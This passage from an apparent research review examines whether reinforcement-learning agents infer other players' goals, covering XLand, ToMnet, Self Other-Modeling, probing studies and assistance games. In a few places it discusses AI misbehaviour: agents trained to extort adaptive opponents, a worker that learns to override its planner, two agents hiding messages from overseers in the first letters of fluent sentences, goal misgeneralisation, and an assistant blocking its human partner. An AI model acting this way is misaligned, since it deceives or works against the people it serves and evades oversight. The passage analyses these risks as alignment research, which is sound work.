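The first player could use either sphere, but its co-player needed the yellow one. Both spheres were equally far away, so the only apparent reason to prefer purple was to leave the yellow one for the co-player. When agents played against copies of themselves, later versions chose purple more often than earlier ones. Choosing purple did not necessarily earn them more reward.

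This looks like the best evidence in the paper that the agents took account of another player's goal. But the co-player always wanted the yellow sphere, and every episode took place in the same world. An agent that had come to prefer purple spheres, or the place where the purple sphere lay, would have produced the same result. An agent might also have avoided whichever sphere the co-player was walking towards, which requires noticing the co-player's movement but not inferring what the co-player wants to do with the sphere.

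The third game was based on Chicken, a standard problem in game theory in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent dominates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each cell lists the agent's payoff first. A player's reward in XLand is never more than 1 per step, so a payoff of 2 means the player has two ways to get the reward. The cooperative option requires, among other things, that the *other* player can see a yellow pyramid. For the dominating options, the player must see the pyramid and the other player must not.

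Agents playing with copies of themselves cooperated more as training went on, but they dominated more when paired with a copy from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires two capable players. A simpler explanation may be that a poorly trained partner wanders off and is often not looking at the pyramid. If the researchers classified behaviour by which option came true, the agent would appear to dominate even if it behaved as it did with a capable partner.

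Both players had the same goal formula in every pairing, and only the amount of training differed. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that the agents' behaviour depends on how *capable* a partner is.

### Looking inside the network

An agent might have information about a co-player's goal that its behavior in these games doesn't reveal. Stooke and colleagues examined the network's internal activity at 180,000 moments sampled from test episodes. They looked at the memory, the part that encodes the agent's own goal, and the output of the module that combines the two.

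For each place, they built a two-dimensional map of 900 points, arranged so that similar patterns of activity fell close together. They then checked whether the moments with some property, such as the agent holding an object, clustered in particular regions of the map. To count a property as present, they had to be able to read it from the map with a *balanced accuracy* of at least 80%:

$$\text{BAC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right).$$

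*TP* and *TN* are the shares of moments correctly labelled as having or lacking the property, and *FP* and *FN* are the shares wrongly labelled as having or lacking it. The first fraction is the success rate on moments with the property, and the second is the rate on moments without it. Averaging them prevents a rare property from looking easy to read. If an agent held an object in 10% of the moments, always answering "not holding" would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

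The researchers could read from the agent's network whether it was early in the episode, whether the agent was holding something, and whether its goal was currently satisfied, even though the agent never sees its reward. They could not read whether the agent had correctly judged every statement in its goal, including those in options it was not pursuing. They conclude that the agent attends mainly to what matters for its current option.

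The researchers did not test whether the network represented the co-player's goal. All ten properties they tested concerned the agent's own situation: the time, what it was holding, how much reward it expected, and the state and structure of its own goal. The finding that attention is narrow is only a weak reason to doubt that the network tracks another player's options, because a rival's goal can matter a great deal for the agent's current option.

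Testing for the co-player's goal with the same map might also have been inconclusive. The map reflects the main patterns in the network's activity, and the researchers built it without specifying which properties it should capture. It could miss information that accounts for only a little of the activity, even if a probe trained to find that information could detect it.

### The Adaptive Agent's cooperative tasks

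AdA, the agent trained in XLand 2.0, shows more elaborate cooperation, but it had no hidden goals to infer in its multiplayer tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains how the Adaptive Agents Team made these tasks. A program generated a single-player game, changed some references to the first player into references to the second, and copied the first player's goal to the second. The players could differ in how much they knew about the production rules, but they always had the same goal, so an agent that assumed this about its partner would always be right.

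Half the training tasks for this version of AdA had two players. Its co-players came from a pool that started with a random player and gained a snapshot of AdA every 500 million steps. After training, AdA improved with repeated trials on almost 90% of the held-out multiplayer tasks.

To see whether cooperation helped, the team compared two copies of AdA playing together with one copy playing alongside a random partner. They used the 216 of 1,000 test tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules did not mention the players. The two copies did far better, both on the first trial and after several. The team took this as a sign that the agents were dividing the work.

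That reading is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the division of labour. Two capable players would tend to find the solution sooner than one even if they searched independently. Many tasks in XLand 2.0 also contain rules that destroy objects the players need, and a partner moving at random may trigger them. A third condition, with two copies of AdA that could not see each other, would help separate coordination from the benefit of having a second capable player.

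The team's recordings provide more direct evidence. In a task called "Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly", two copies of AdA at first explored, sometimes separately and sometimes together. With more trials, they settled into different roles and shortened their routes. To do this, each may have had to anticipate the other's next move. But predicting which of several plans a partner will follow towards a known goal is a different problem from finding out what the partner wants.

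Another task looks more like one player serving another's goal. Both players earn reward when the first player holds a yellow sphere, which they must produce by triggering three rules in the right order. The second player benefits from helping because its own goal includes the same condition. If only the first player's goal changed, the second would have no reason to help with the new one.

### Swapping the co-player's goal

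In *Mind the Gap*, a review of deep-learning research on theory of mind, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts can explain many of the field's findings. A shortcut is a cue that lets an agent get the right answer in a given task without the ability the task is meant to measure. An agent that followed the rule "tag whoever holds my object" would be using one. The 2021 experiments don't show whether XLand's agents use theory of mind or only such shortcuts.

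A better test would keep the world the same and swap the co-player's hidden goal. XLand makes this easy because one trained network can play a co-player with any goal, so researchers can change the goal without changing the co-player's skill.

Three of the hand-written rock, paper, scissors tasks come close to testing this. The co-player always goes for the yellow sphere in one, the purple in another and the black in the third. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent earned some reward in all three, but it could have done so by stealing whichever sphere the co-player picked up. Stronger evidence would be the agent choosing differently across the tasks *before* the co-player has picked anything up.

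The conflict-avoidance game could provide such a test. In version A, the co-player wants the yellow sphere on the grey floor, and in version B it wants the purple sphere there. The agent can use either sphere in both versions. For the first few seconds, the co-player follows the same script each time, walking straight ahead between the spheres. An agent that merely prefers purple will choose purple both times, whereas one that responds to the co-player's goal should choose purple in A and yellow in B.

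The researchers could run each version many times and compare how often the agent takes each action *a* at step *t*:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| P(a_t = a \mid A) - P(a_t = a \mid B) \right|.$$

*D* is 0 if the agent behaves identically in the two versions and 1 if its actions never overlap. How to interpret a difference depends on when it appears.

| Stage | What differs between A and B | What a difference in the agent's behaviour would suggest |
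|---|---|---|
| Scripted opening | Nothing the agent can see | Chance, or a fault that reveals the goal |
| Co-player turns towards a sphere | Its direction of movement | The agent anticipates or reacts to that movement |
| Co-player picks up a sphere | Which sphere is available | The agent may only be reacting to the result |

A difference at the second stage would be better evidence than anything in the 2021 experiments, but a simple rule such as "take the sphere the co-player isn't approaching" could still produce it. XLand 2.0's repeated trials would make it possible to rule this out by having the co-player reveal its goal earlier. In the first trial, the agent watches the co-player carry the yellow sphere to the grey floor in version A, or the purple sphere in version B. In the second, the spheres have changed places and the co-player makes the same opening moves in both versions. The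 agent now sees the same thing in A and B, so if it heads for different spheres between versions during the opening, it must be using what it remembers from the first trial. Because the spheres have moved, remembering the co-player's route is not enough.

The agent might still have learned only that the co-player goes for yellow things. A stricter test would keep the object the same and change what the co-player wants to do with it. Suppose the co-player always goes for the yellow sphere, but wants it on the grey floor in one version and on the orange floor in the other. Putting it on the orange floor would also satisfy the agent's goal. An agent that had inferred what the co-player wanted could leave the sphere alone in that version and collect the reward once the co-player had put it there. An agent that tags anyone holding a relevant object would tag the co-player in both versions.

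The test also needs to give the agent a reason to respond to the other player's goal. In the original conflict-avoidance game, choosing the other sphere did not reliably increase the reward, so an agent could have inferred the goal and had no use for it. If the agent still didn't respond when doing so clearly increased its reward, its network might contain the information anyway, and only a probe could show whether it did. If the agent did respond, that would not show it was trying to help the other player, because it might leave the yellow sphere to a rival only to earn its own reward sooner from the purple one.

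## What happens when agents are trained or probed for goal inference?

Stooke and colleagues did not train XLand's agents to infer a co-player's goal or look for that goal inside the agents' networks. Three other groups had each tried one of these approaches in 2018, in much smaller worlds. The first trained a separate network to watch agents and predict their behavior. The second built an agent that infers its co-player's goal by working out which goal would have led it to make the same moves. The third trained agents in the usual way, then tried to read co-players' goals from the agents' networks. Researchers returned to these ideas in 2025 and 2026, often to find out whether agents that pass such tests are really inferring anything.

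### A network that watches

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer called ToMnet that takes no actions in the world itself. It receives recordings of an agent's past episodes and the beginning of a new one, and has to predict what the agent will do next. It has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_{\text{char}} &= \sum_j f(\tau_j), \\
e_{\text{mental}} &= g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}}), \\
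\hat\pi(a) &= h(a \mid s, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

ToMnet's "character net" *f* turns each past episode *τⱼ* into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. Its "mental state net" *g* summarises the current episode so far. Its "prediction net" *h* combines both summaries with the current state *s* to predict the agent's next action and which object it will eventually take. In Bayesian terms, training gives ToMnet a prior over agents in general, and the character summary is its posterior for one agent. Ying and colleagues had to write a planner and a list of goals by hand for their Bayesian model, whereas ToMnet learns how agents behave from examples.

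In the test of goal inference, each agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing four objects. It strongly preferred one of them and received a penalty of 0.01 for every move. After observing a single episode, ToMnet predicted the agent's behaviour in a new maze, and its predictions broadly matched what the agent did. When the researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's character to two numbers, the summaries of agents with the same favourite object were close together, although the researchers had given ToMnet no information that agents had favourites.

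The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a penalty of 0.5 per move, so these agents usually took the nearest object. When ToMnet was shown an agent taking a long route to the orange object, it confidently predicted that the agent would choose orange again. When the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction was less confident, since the choice could reflect either a preference or the movement penalty.

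ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that others can have false beliefs. In the classic version, someone moves an object while Sally is away, and the child must say where Sally thinks it is. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite blue object but had to visit a star before coming back for it. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a five-by-five window around itself, while ToMnet was given the whole grid. Agents that saw the swap became much less likely to turn back, while agents that could not see it still headed for the old location. ToMnet predicted both patterns, though it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

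ToMnet-N, a replication published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also predicted agents' paths accurately, but its report attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which showed false-belief scenarios. Familiarity with swaps cannot fully explain the original result, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got qualitatively the same curves from an observer that had never seen a swap in training.

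However, an observer could pass more simply by learning that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move, because anything outside a window centred on the agent is also far away. ToMnet did adjust its predictions to agents with larger or smaller windows, but this requires only a different distance cutoff for each agent. Walls that hid nearby objects would show whether the observer was tracking what the agent had seen or only how far away things were.

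ToMnet did not act on its predictions, and the agents it observed were alone in their mazes. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network in an agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, the network estimates which of several predefined intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion. It learns from correct labels supplied by the game, which developers would not have for people's intentions. An intention to pick up an onion is also much closer to the next visible action than a goal such as finishing a particular dish.

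### Using one's own policy to explain another's moves

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a single network two jobs. When the agent acts, the network takes the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the co-player's goal, and outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward:

$$(\pi, V) = f(s_{\text{self}},\ z_{\text{self}},\ \tilde z_{\text{other}};\ \theta).$$

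To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network with the roles exchanged. The state now describes the world from the co-player's position, and the guessed goal goes where the agent's own goal usually goes. The agent then looks for the goal under which its own policy would most probably have produced the action it just saw:

$$\tilde z_{\text{other}} \leftarrow \arg\max_z\ \log \pi_f(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}},\ z,\ z_{\text{self}};\ \theta).$$

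During this search, the network's weights *θ* stay fixed and only the guess changes, usually by ten small adjustments after each move. The agent's own policy therefore provides the likelihood, which came from the Boltzmann model in the earlier Bayesian example. The designer does not have to specify how rationally the co-player acts, but the method assumes that the co-player acts much as the agent would. The policy also receives only the most likely goal, so it cannot account for the agent's uncertainty.

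The researchers tested this method, Self Other-Modeling, in three grid games where players saw the whole board but not each other's goals. In the coin game, each of two players had a colour as its goal and ten moves to collect coins. There were four coins in each of three colours. Both players received the same reward at the end. The game squared the number of coins collected in each colour, added the squares for the two players' colours, and subtracted the square for the remaining colour.

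Suppose the players' colours are orange and cyan, and together they have collected two orange coins, two cyan and one red. Their reward so far is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. Another cyan coin would raise it to 4 + 9 − 1 = 12, but another red one would lower it to 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. If the orange player can reach one cyan coin and one red coin but doesn't know which colour its partner wants, picking one at random adds 1 to the reward on average. If it does know, it can take the cyan coin and add 5.

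Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the colour neither player wanted. Three kinds of comparison agent collected equal numbers of both colours. One had no model of the partner, and the other two were also trained to predict the partner's next action. Those two predicted it correctly about half the time but still did not learn which coins would help. An agent can predict a partner's next action from the partner's position or habits without knowing the partner's goal.

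In the recipe game, players competed for scarce ingredients. Agents using the method won about 75 to 80% of games against the comparison agents, which won 15 to 20%. The agents using the method lost by a large margin to agents that knew the opponent's recipe, so better inference could still have improved their results a lot.

In the door game, both players earned 3 when either reached its goal and lost 0.1 for each step. Every goal lay behind a door that stayed open only while someone stood on the matching switch. One player therefore had to give up its own goal, infer the other's and hold the right door open. The method's advantage was smaller in this game. Its agents had to learn both roles before they could use their own policies to interpret a partner's moves, and they took longer to identify the goal.

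Across the three games, the agents correctly inferred the co-player's goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. An inference counted as correct only if it stayed correct until the end of the game, which excludes lucky guesses along the way. In the coin and recipe games, the agents made 80% of their correct inferences within the first five steps.

These figures are well above chance (one in five for the doors, for example), but behaviour was not always the only clue. In the recipe game, the researchers always chose recipes that shared an ingredient, so a player's own recipe ruled out one of the four possibilities before anyone moved. XLand's method of generating games creates a similar link between players' goals. Raileanu and colleagues left playing with new partners and modelling partners unlike oneself to future work, and both matter for an assistant.

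### Reading co-players' targets from a trained network

In the study behind *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, nobody designed the agents to infer anything. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, and all received the same reward at each step:

$$r = -\sum_i \min_j d_{ij} - c,$$

where *dᵢⱼ* measures how far agent *j* is from landmark *i*, and *c* counts the collisions. (The paper omits the first minus sign, which would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks.) Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units and trained for 100,000 episodes with the method of Lowe and colleagues.

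The researchers then recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end of the episode. From the first hidden layer, the probes predicted the other agents' landmarks with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for a random guess. Accuracy was lower from the second hidden layer and from the network's inputs, and no better than chance from its outputs. All the information in the hidden layers comes from the inputs, so the first layer must have rearranged it into a form that a linear probe can use.

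The probes predicted a limited kind of intention. All the agents shared the goal of covering every landmark, so the probes were predicting how they would divide the work. The networks had no memory, and their inputs included the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so an agent could infer another's direction of movement only from its current position. The probes beat chance even at the first step, before any agent's behaviour could have revealed anything.

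Chance may also be too low a baseline. If each of the three agents goes to a different landmark and one is heading for A, the other two will end up at B and C. Knowing only the first agent's destination is then enough to guess another agent's with 50% accuracy, so results near the top of the 50 to 70% range are better evidence of goal inference than results near the bottom.

Under the standard training, agents also developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of the episodes where the team covered every landmark, so a probe could predict that agent's landmark almost perfectly by always outputting the same one. The researchers avoided this by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode, and they report probe results for agents trained this way.

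Having favourite landmarks made the agents coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. The researchers paired each trained agent with two scripted "Sheldon" agents that always went straight to fixed landmarks. When the trained agent's favourite was free, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. When the free landmark was one of the other two, the team did so in only 5% or 2% of episodes, depending on the landmark. The scripted partners' goals were very easy to infer, but the trained agent had learned a division of labour that seldom required it to infer them.

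Shuffled agents succeeded about equally often with trained and scripted partners. Training with an ensemble, in which each position had several agents, improved results with familiar partners, but a gap between trained and scripted partners remained. Variety among co-players thus closed the gap only when it broke the habit the agents relied on.

### What would show that an agent uses the information

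A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the information inside the network without changing what the agent sees, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

The landmark game is simple enough to show how this would work. Suppose a probe on the first agent computes a score *wₖ · h + bₖ* for each landmark *k*, where *h* is the activity in the hidden layer, and predicts that the second agent will cover the landmark with the highest score. To change the prediction from A to B, a researcher could add

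$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_B - w_A),$$

which raises B's score relative to A's by *α‖w_B − w_A‖²*. If the first agent was heading for B and uses the information, it should now leave B to the second agent and go to A. A push of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. The researcher would also have to check that the push had not directly altered the first agent's own destination, since the network may store the two together.

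*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment of this type on a single agent in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. The researchers used what their probes had learned to make the agent form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen. In the network's third layer, interventions on the agent's route succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for probes with random weights. For the boxes' routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes detect. However, the experiment covers only the agent's own plans. Testing a co-player's goal in the same way would need a game in which that goal should change what the agent does.

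Rabinowitz and colleagues tried a cruder intervention on an observer model, ToMnet. They shuffled its character summaries so that the prediction net received a summary of the wrong agent. On new agents, its error in predicting which object an agent would take rose from 0.14 to 0.78. A version with neither a character net nor a mental state net had an error of only 0.36, so a wrong summary was worse than none. The prediction net was clearly relying on the summaries, but the experiment doesn't show which of their contents mattered, for example a preference for the blue object or some habit that goes with it.

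*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues that accurate attributions alone do not show that a model represents beliefs and desires separately, and describes a more specific test for observers. The researchers freeze the trained observer, edit its estimate of an agent's belief or desire partway through an episode, and record which goal it then predicts. They also put the simulated agent into the edited mental state and record which goal it pursues. If the two goals match, the edited estimate affects the observer's prediction in the same way that the corresponding belief or desire affects the agent's behavior. The test requires a simulator that lets researchers set an agent's mental state directly.

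### Learning about a co-player within an episode

ToMnet and Self Other-Modeling each have a component designed to model other agents. Networks that process long sequences may not need one, because they can adapt to a new situation from what has happened so far without changing their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google studied it in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in that round by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

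Each learning agent played half its training episodes against another learner and half against a randomly chosen opponent with a fixed strategy, without being told which opponent it had. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

It can be hard to work out which strategy an opponent is following. Suppose one opponent always cooperates, so the best reply is to defect. Another cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move, so the best reply is to cooperate, at least until the game is nearly over. Both opponents behave identically as long as the learner cooperates, so the learner has to defect once to tell them apart. XLand's agents failed to experiment with co-players when doing so would have helped them.

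One of the two training methods starts from a sequence model that learns to predict the agent's whole stream of actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the model to simulate how the game might continue after each action, and adjusts the model's own action probabilities accordingly:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,\hat Q(x, a)\big).$$

Here *x* is the history of the episode, *p* is the sequence model's prediction, *Q̂* is the simulated value of the action and *β* sets the weight of that value. The other method was standard reinforcement learning without such a model.

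An agent trained only against the fixed strategies found the best reply to its opponent within an episode. In the mixed pool, agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed the need for inference in two ways. In one experiment, they told the learners at the start which opponent they faced, and in the other, they trained each learner only against one other learner. The agents ended up defecting in both cases.

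The researchers explain that an agent that adapts to its opponent is open to exploitation, because the opponent can influence what it learns. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate on unequal terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The ability to infer what a partner is doing therefore made the agents both more cooperative and easier to manipulate.

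All of this concerns opponents' strategies rather than their goals, since every player had the same known payoffs. The learners also saw their own rewards, so they could have found a good reply partly by trial and error, without any model of the opponent. Giving opponents different hidden payoffs would bring the experiment closer to goal inference. The learner would then need to distinguish a player that prefers to defect from one that would rather cooperate but defects because it expects to be exploited.

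### Worlds where every agent has to model the others

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) designed SymmToM, a world in which every agent watches, moves, speaks and listens. They list four requirements for such a world: all agents have the same possible actions, no agent sees everything, each can observe the others at least partly, and agents benefit from gathering information.

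In the grid, agents earn reward by exchanging pieces of information. They see the whole board but hear only their immediate neighbours, so they have to work out what others may have told each other out of earshot. They don't have to infer goals, because everyone's goal is public.

The researchers compared agents with no memory, agents with a general-purpose memory, agents with a purpose-built record of what others probably knew, and "oracle" agents that were told directly what others knew. With four agents on a six-by-six grid and four pieces of information, the memoryless agents scored 34 on average, the best agents with a purpose-built record 40, and the oracle agents 70, so knowing more about the others would have helped considerably. With twelve pieces of information, the oracle agents scored only 32, while a simple hand-written strategy scored 74. Inference was no longer the main obstacle,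 because even the oracle agents had not learned how to act on what they knew about the others.

Separate tests of individual abilities were also hard to interpret. In one, the tested agent had to go where another agent would go next, given what that other agent knew. The oracle agents passed in 76% of trials, but the memoryless agents passed in 74%. In another, which required remembering what the other agent had already heard, the oracle agents never succeeded. Without the oracle and memoryless agents for comparison, a high score on the first test might have been taken as evidence of sophisticated reasoning, and failure on the second as evidence that an agent lacked it. EnactToM, the 2026 benchmark from the opening section, similarly tests whether language models can act on what others know.

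### When agents learn to infer goals

Agents have little reason to infer goals that they already know or that never change. The best experimental evidence comes from Weis and colleagues, whose agents stopped cooperating when the researchers identified the opponent or removed the variety of opponents, though this evidence concerns strategies in one very simple game. The landmark agents fit the same pattern, since their partners had settled habits and there was nothing to find out about them.

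The inference must also come early enough to increase the player's reward. In the coin game, a player can collect its own colour while it watches its partner, so it loses little by waiting, and every coin after a correct inference is worth more. In the door game, the player at the switches can do nothing useful until it knows which door to open. Each extra step reduces the reward by 0.1, and players who run out of time lose the whole reward of 3. This gives them a strong reason to learn, but the method helped them less because the inference often came late.

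The third condition is that no easier strategy works as well as inferring the co-player's goal. The agent's own goal may reveal the co-player's, as it partly does in the recipe game and in XLand. A visible fact, such as who is holding an object, may be enough to choose a good action. Partners may also have habits that the agent can memorise. A designer can remove some of these shortcuts by drawing the players' goals independently, hiding their identities and making different goals produce the same behaviour for the first few steps. Identical early behaviour makes early inference harder, so the behaviour has to diverge while the agent still has time to act on the difference.

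Even these conditions may not be enough. The coin game largely met them, and the comparison agents had memory and a clear incentive to learn their partner's colour, but they never learned to favour that colour. The agents that did learn had an input reserved for the partner's goal and a procedure for filling it in. However, the comparison networks were small, with 64 hidden units, and the ordinary reinforcement learners of 2026 adapted to their opponents without such an input. Researchers could easily use the coin game, which has known colours and only 20 steps, to test whether larger networks would also learn hidden goals without one.

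## Can an agent be trained to serve another agent's goal?

XLand's training can reward an agent for using what it knows about another player's goal, but never for serving that goal. Even in AdA's cooperative tasks, the players had identical goals, so each player was still pursuing its own goal.

Closing this gap would take only a small change to the reward. XLand already calculates every player's reward at each step, so it could give an assistant the reward of its *principal*, the player it has to help:

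$$r_t^{\text{assistant}} = r_{g_1}(s_t).$$

Here *g₁* is the principal's goal, which the assistant cannot see. The assistant corresponds to a robot with no goal of its own and a ρ of 1 in Chandra and colleagues' model of the robot and the cheese.

However, the right reward does not guarantee that the assistant learns to serve its principal's goal. Suppose every principal in training wants a sphere on an orange floor. An assistant can earn full reward by carrying spheres to orange floors while ignoring its principal, and it may keep doing this for a new principal who wants a cube on a grey floor. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct.

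### Three proposals

People discussing AI alignment online have suggested several ways to train agents to help others in simulated worlds. All of these methods vary whom the agent has to help and what those agents want, which is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

In 2021, a commenter suggested adding assistants to XLand. The ordinary agents would keep their goals and rewards, and each would have a varying number of assistants. Each assistant would be given a description of the goal of the agent it served, but would have to work out that agent's true reward by watching its behavior. The commenter hoped that training across XLand's many games would produce an assistant that could take an instruction and refine its understanding by observation.

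This design leaves nothing to infer, because an XLand goal formula determines the reward exactly. Designers could fix that by withholding part of the formula, much as XLand 2.0 hides parts of its production rules. A harder problem is that the principals would be reinforcement learners, so an assistant might learn to interpret their habits and then misread people. The designers could include principals trained to imitate people, but that would require recordings of people, and much of XLand's appeal is that it generates its own training data.

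A proposal from 2020 splits a task between a planner and a worker. The planner receives detailed instructions in ordinary language for a task too complicated for it to do alone. The worker earns the same reward but never sees the instructions, only short commands or feedback from the planner. The instructions and the reward change even within an episode, so the worker has to keep listening to the planner. The worker also trains with many planners so that it does not adapt to just one. For any other goal the worker might learn, the designers try to include an environment where pursuing that goal earns less reward than obeying the planner.

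The worker is still rewarded for results, and obedience is only a means to them. If the worker sees more than the planner or reasons better, it will sometimes earn more reward for both of them by ignoring a mistaken command, and training will reinforce this. The proposal limits what the worker can see and do so that the planner usually knows better. That may work in training, but it excludes the case of an assistant that knows more than the person it works for. The two agents might also develop a private code instead of using ordinary language. A commenter suggested penalising messages that a language model does not recognise as English, but pointed out that fluent sentences could still hide a code in the first letters of their words.

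In a 2022 proposal, the agent has no assigned principal. It would start with general drives to predict the world and to increase its own ability to act in it. It would then learn to recognise other agents and come to act for their values, or for their *empowerment*, meaning their ability to bring about whatever they might want. Training would include agents with very different values, in the hope that the agent would learn and serve human values when it met people.

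One critic doubted that a simple, general rule could pick out the right beneficiaries. A simple animatronic robot gives people a strong impression of agency, but an AI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing. The proposer replied that people also empathise with animals and even imaginary beings, as a side effect of the very general mechanism that makes them care about one another. This reply makes it more plausible that such a mechanism could exist. But the proposer also concedes that the mechanism responds to too many things, and an AI with the same flaw might put a robot's options ahead of a person's.

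### The assistance game

The 2021 proposal draws on an existing mathematical framework called *assistance games*. In these two-player games, both players receive rewards from the principal's reward function, which only the principal knows. *AssistanceZero* traces the idea to a 2014 paper and a 2016 paper that called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

An assistance game consists of

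$$\big(S,\ A^H,\ A^R,\ \Theta,\ p(s_1, \theta),\ P,\ R,\ \gamma\big),$$

where *S* is the set of states, *Aᴴ* and *Aᴿ* are the actions available to the human (the principal) and the assistant, and *Θ* is the set of possible goals. At the start, the game draws a first state *s₁* and a goal *θ* from the distribution *p*. At each step, both players act, *P* gives the probabilities of the next state, and both receive the same reward *R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)*. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The players' joint score is

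$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big],$$

where *rₜ* is the reward that both players receive at step *t*, and *T* is the last step.

The principal's policy, *π_H(aᴴ | s, θ)*, depends on the goal *θ*, but the assistant's policy, *π_R(aᴿ | h)*, depends only on the history *h*. The goal can therefore affect the assistant's actions only through what the principal does. If the principal's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-player problem in which the goal is a hidden part of the state. XLand's agents also face a single-player problem with hidden goals, but their reward does not depend on the other player's goal.

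What the assistant can learn from the principal's action depends on the principal's whole policy, including what the principal would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates assistance games with a person who wants to build one of two block shapes and can usually place the next block either to the side or on top. If the person places it on top, the assistant can tell which shape they want if they would do so for only one of the shapes, but learns nothing if they would do so for both.

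An assistance game also gives the assistant a reason to find out the goal before acting. Suppose a principal wants either the purple or the yellow sphere, and the assistant can fetch only one. Fetching the right sphere earns 10 and fetching the wrong one loses 10. If the assistant gives purple a probability of *p*, fetching it is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

At even odds this is 0, no better than doing nothing. Now suppose the assistant can first watch the principal, at a cost of 3 for the delay, and that what it sees points to the right sphere 8 times in 9. Watching and then fetching the indicated sphere is worth

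$$\frac{8}{9}\cdot 10 - \frac{1}{9}\cdot 10 - 3 \approx 4.8.$$

Whether the assistant should watch first depends on how sure it already is. If it gives purple a probability of 2/3, fetching the purple sphere at once earns about 3.3 on average, so it should still watch. At 4/5, fetching it at once earns 6 on average, so it should act. The break-even probability is about 0.74. The signal's accuracy also matters. At even odds, if watching reduces the reward by 3, it is worthwhile only when the signal is right more than 65% of the time.

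*MindZero* (2026) poses a similar problem in a grid world, where a person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours and a helper has to work out which ones. Success is measured by how much the helper speeds the person up. The helper can lose time by waiting too long, and even more by helping with the wrong pair and having to change course.

An assistant that talks to its principal can ask a question instead of watching. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models, with the user's intention written in ordinary language. Such an assistant needs a model of how users respond. To make the test more realistic, the researchers give it a model that doesn't match the simulated user it meets. In the sphere example, this would be like an assistant believing its signal is right 8 times in 9 when it is right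 only 6 times in 9. It would expect to gain 4.8 from watching but would gain only 10/3 − 3, or about 0.3.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* is the most ambitious test of assistance games in this kind of world. The researchers built a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a real or simulated person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and the houses come from a collection designed by people. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

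The reward counts progress towards the finished house:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where *d* is the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current state into the goal, *s* is the state before both players act and *s′* is the state afterwards. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes.)

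The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. Working with a simulated person who imitated human players, the PPO assistant built 0% of the house. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. PPO could easily build houses when it knew the plan, which suggests that it failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time.

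The best version of PPO built 7.2% of the house. It had no memory, got extra training in placing the correct blocks, and earned reward only for its own actions. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may gain by keeping the person from placing blocks. Such an assistant would no longer be playing an assistance game, even though it would still be building the house the person wanted.

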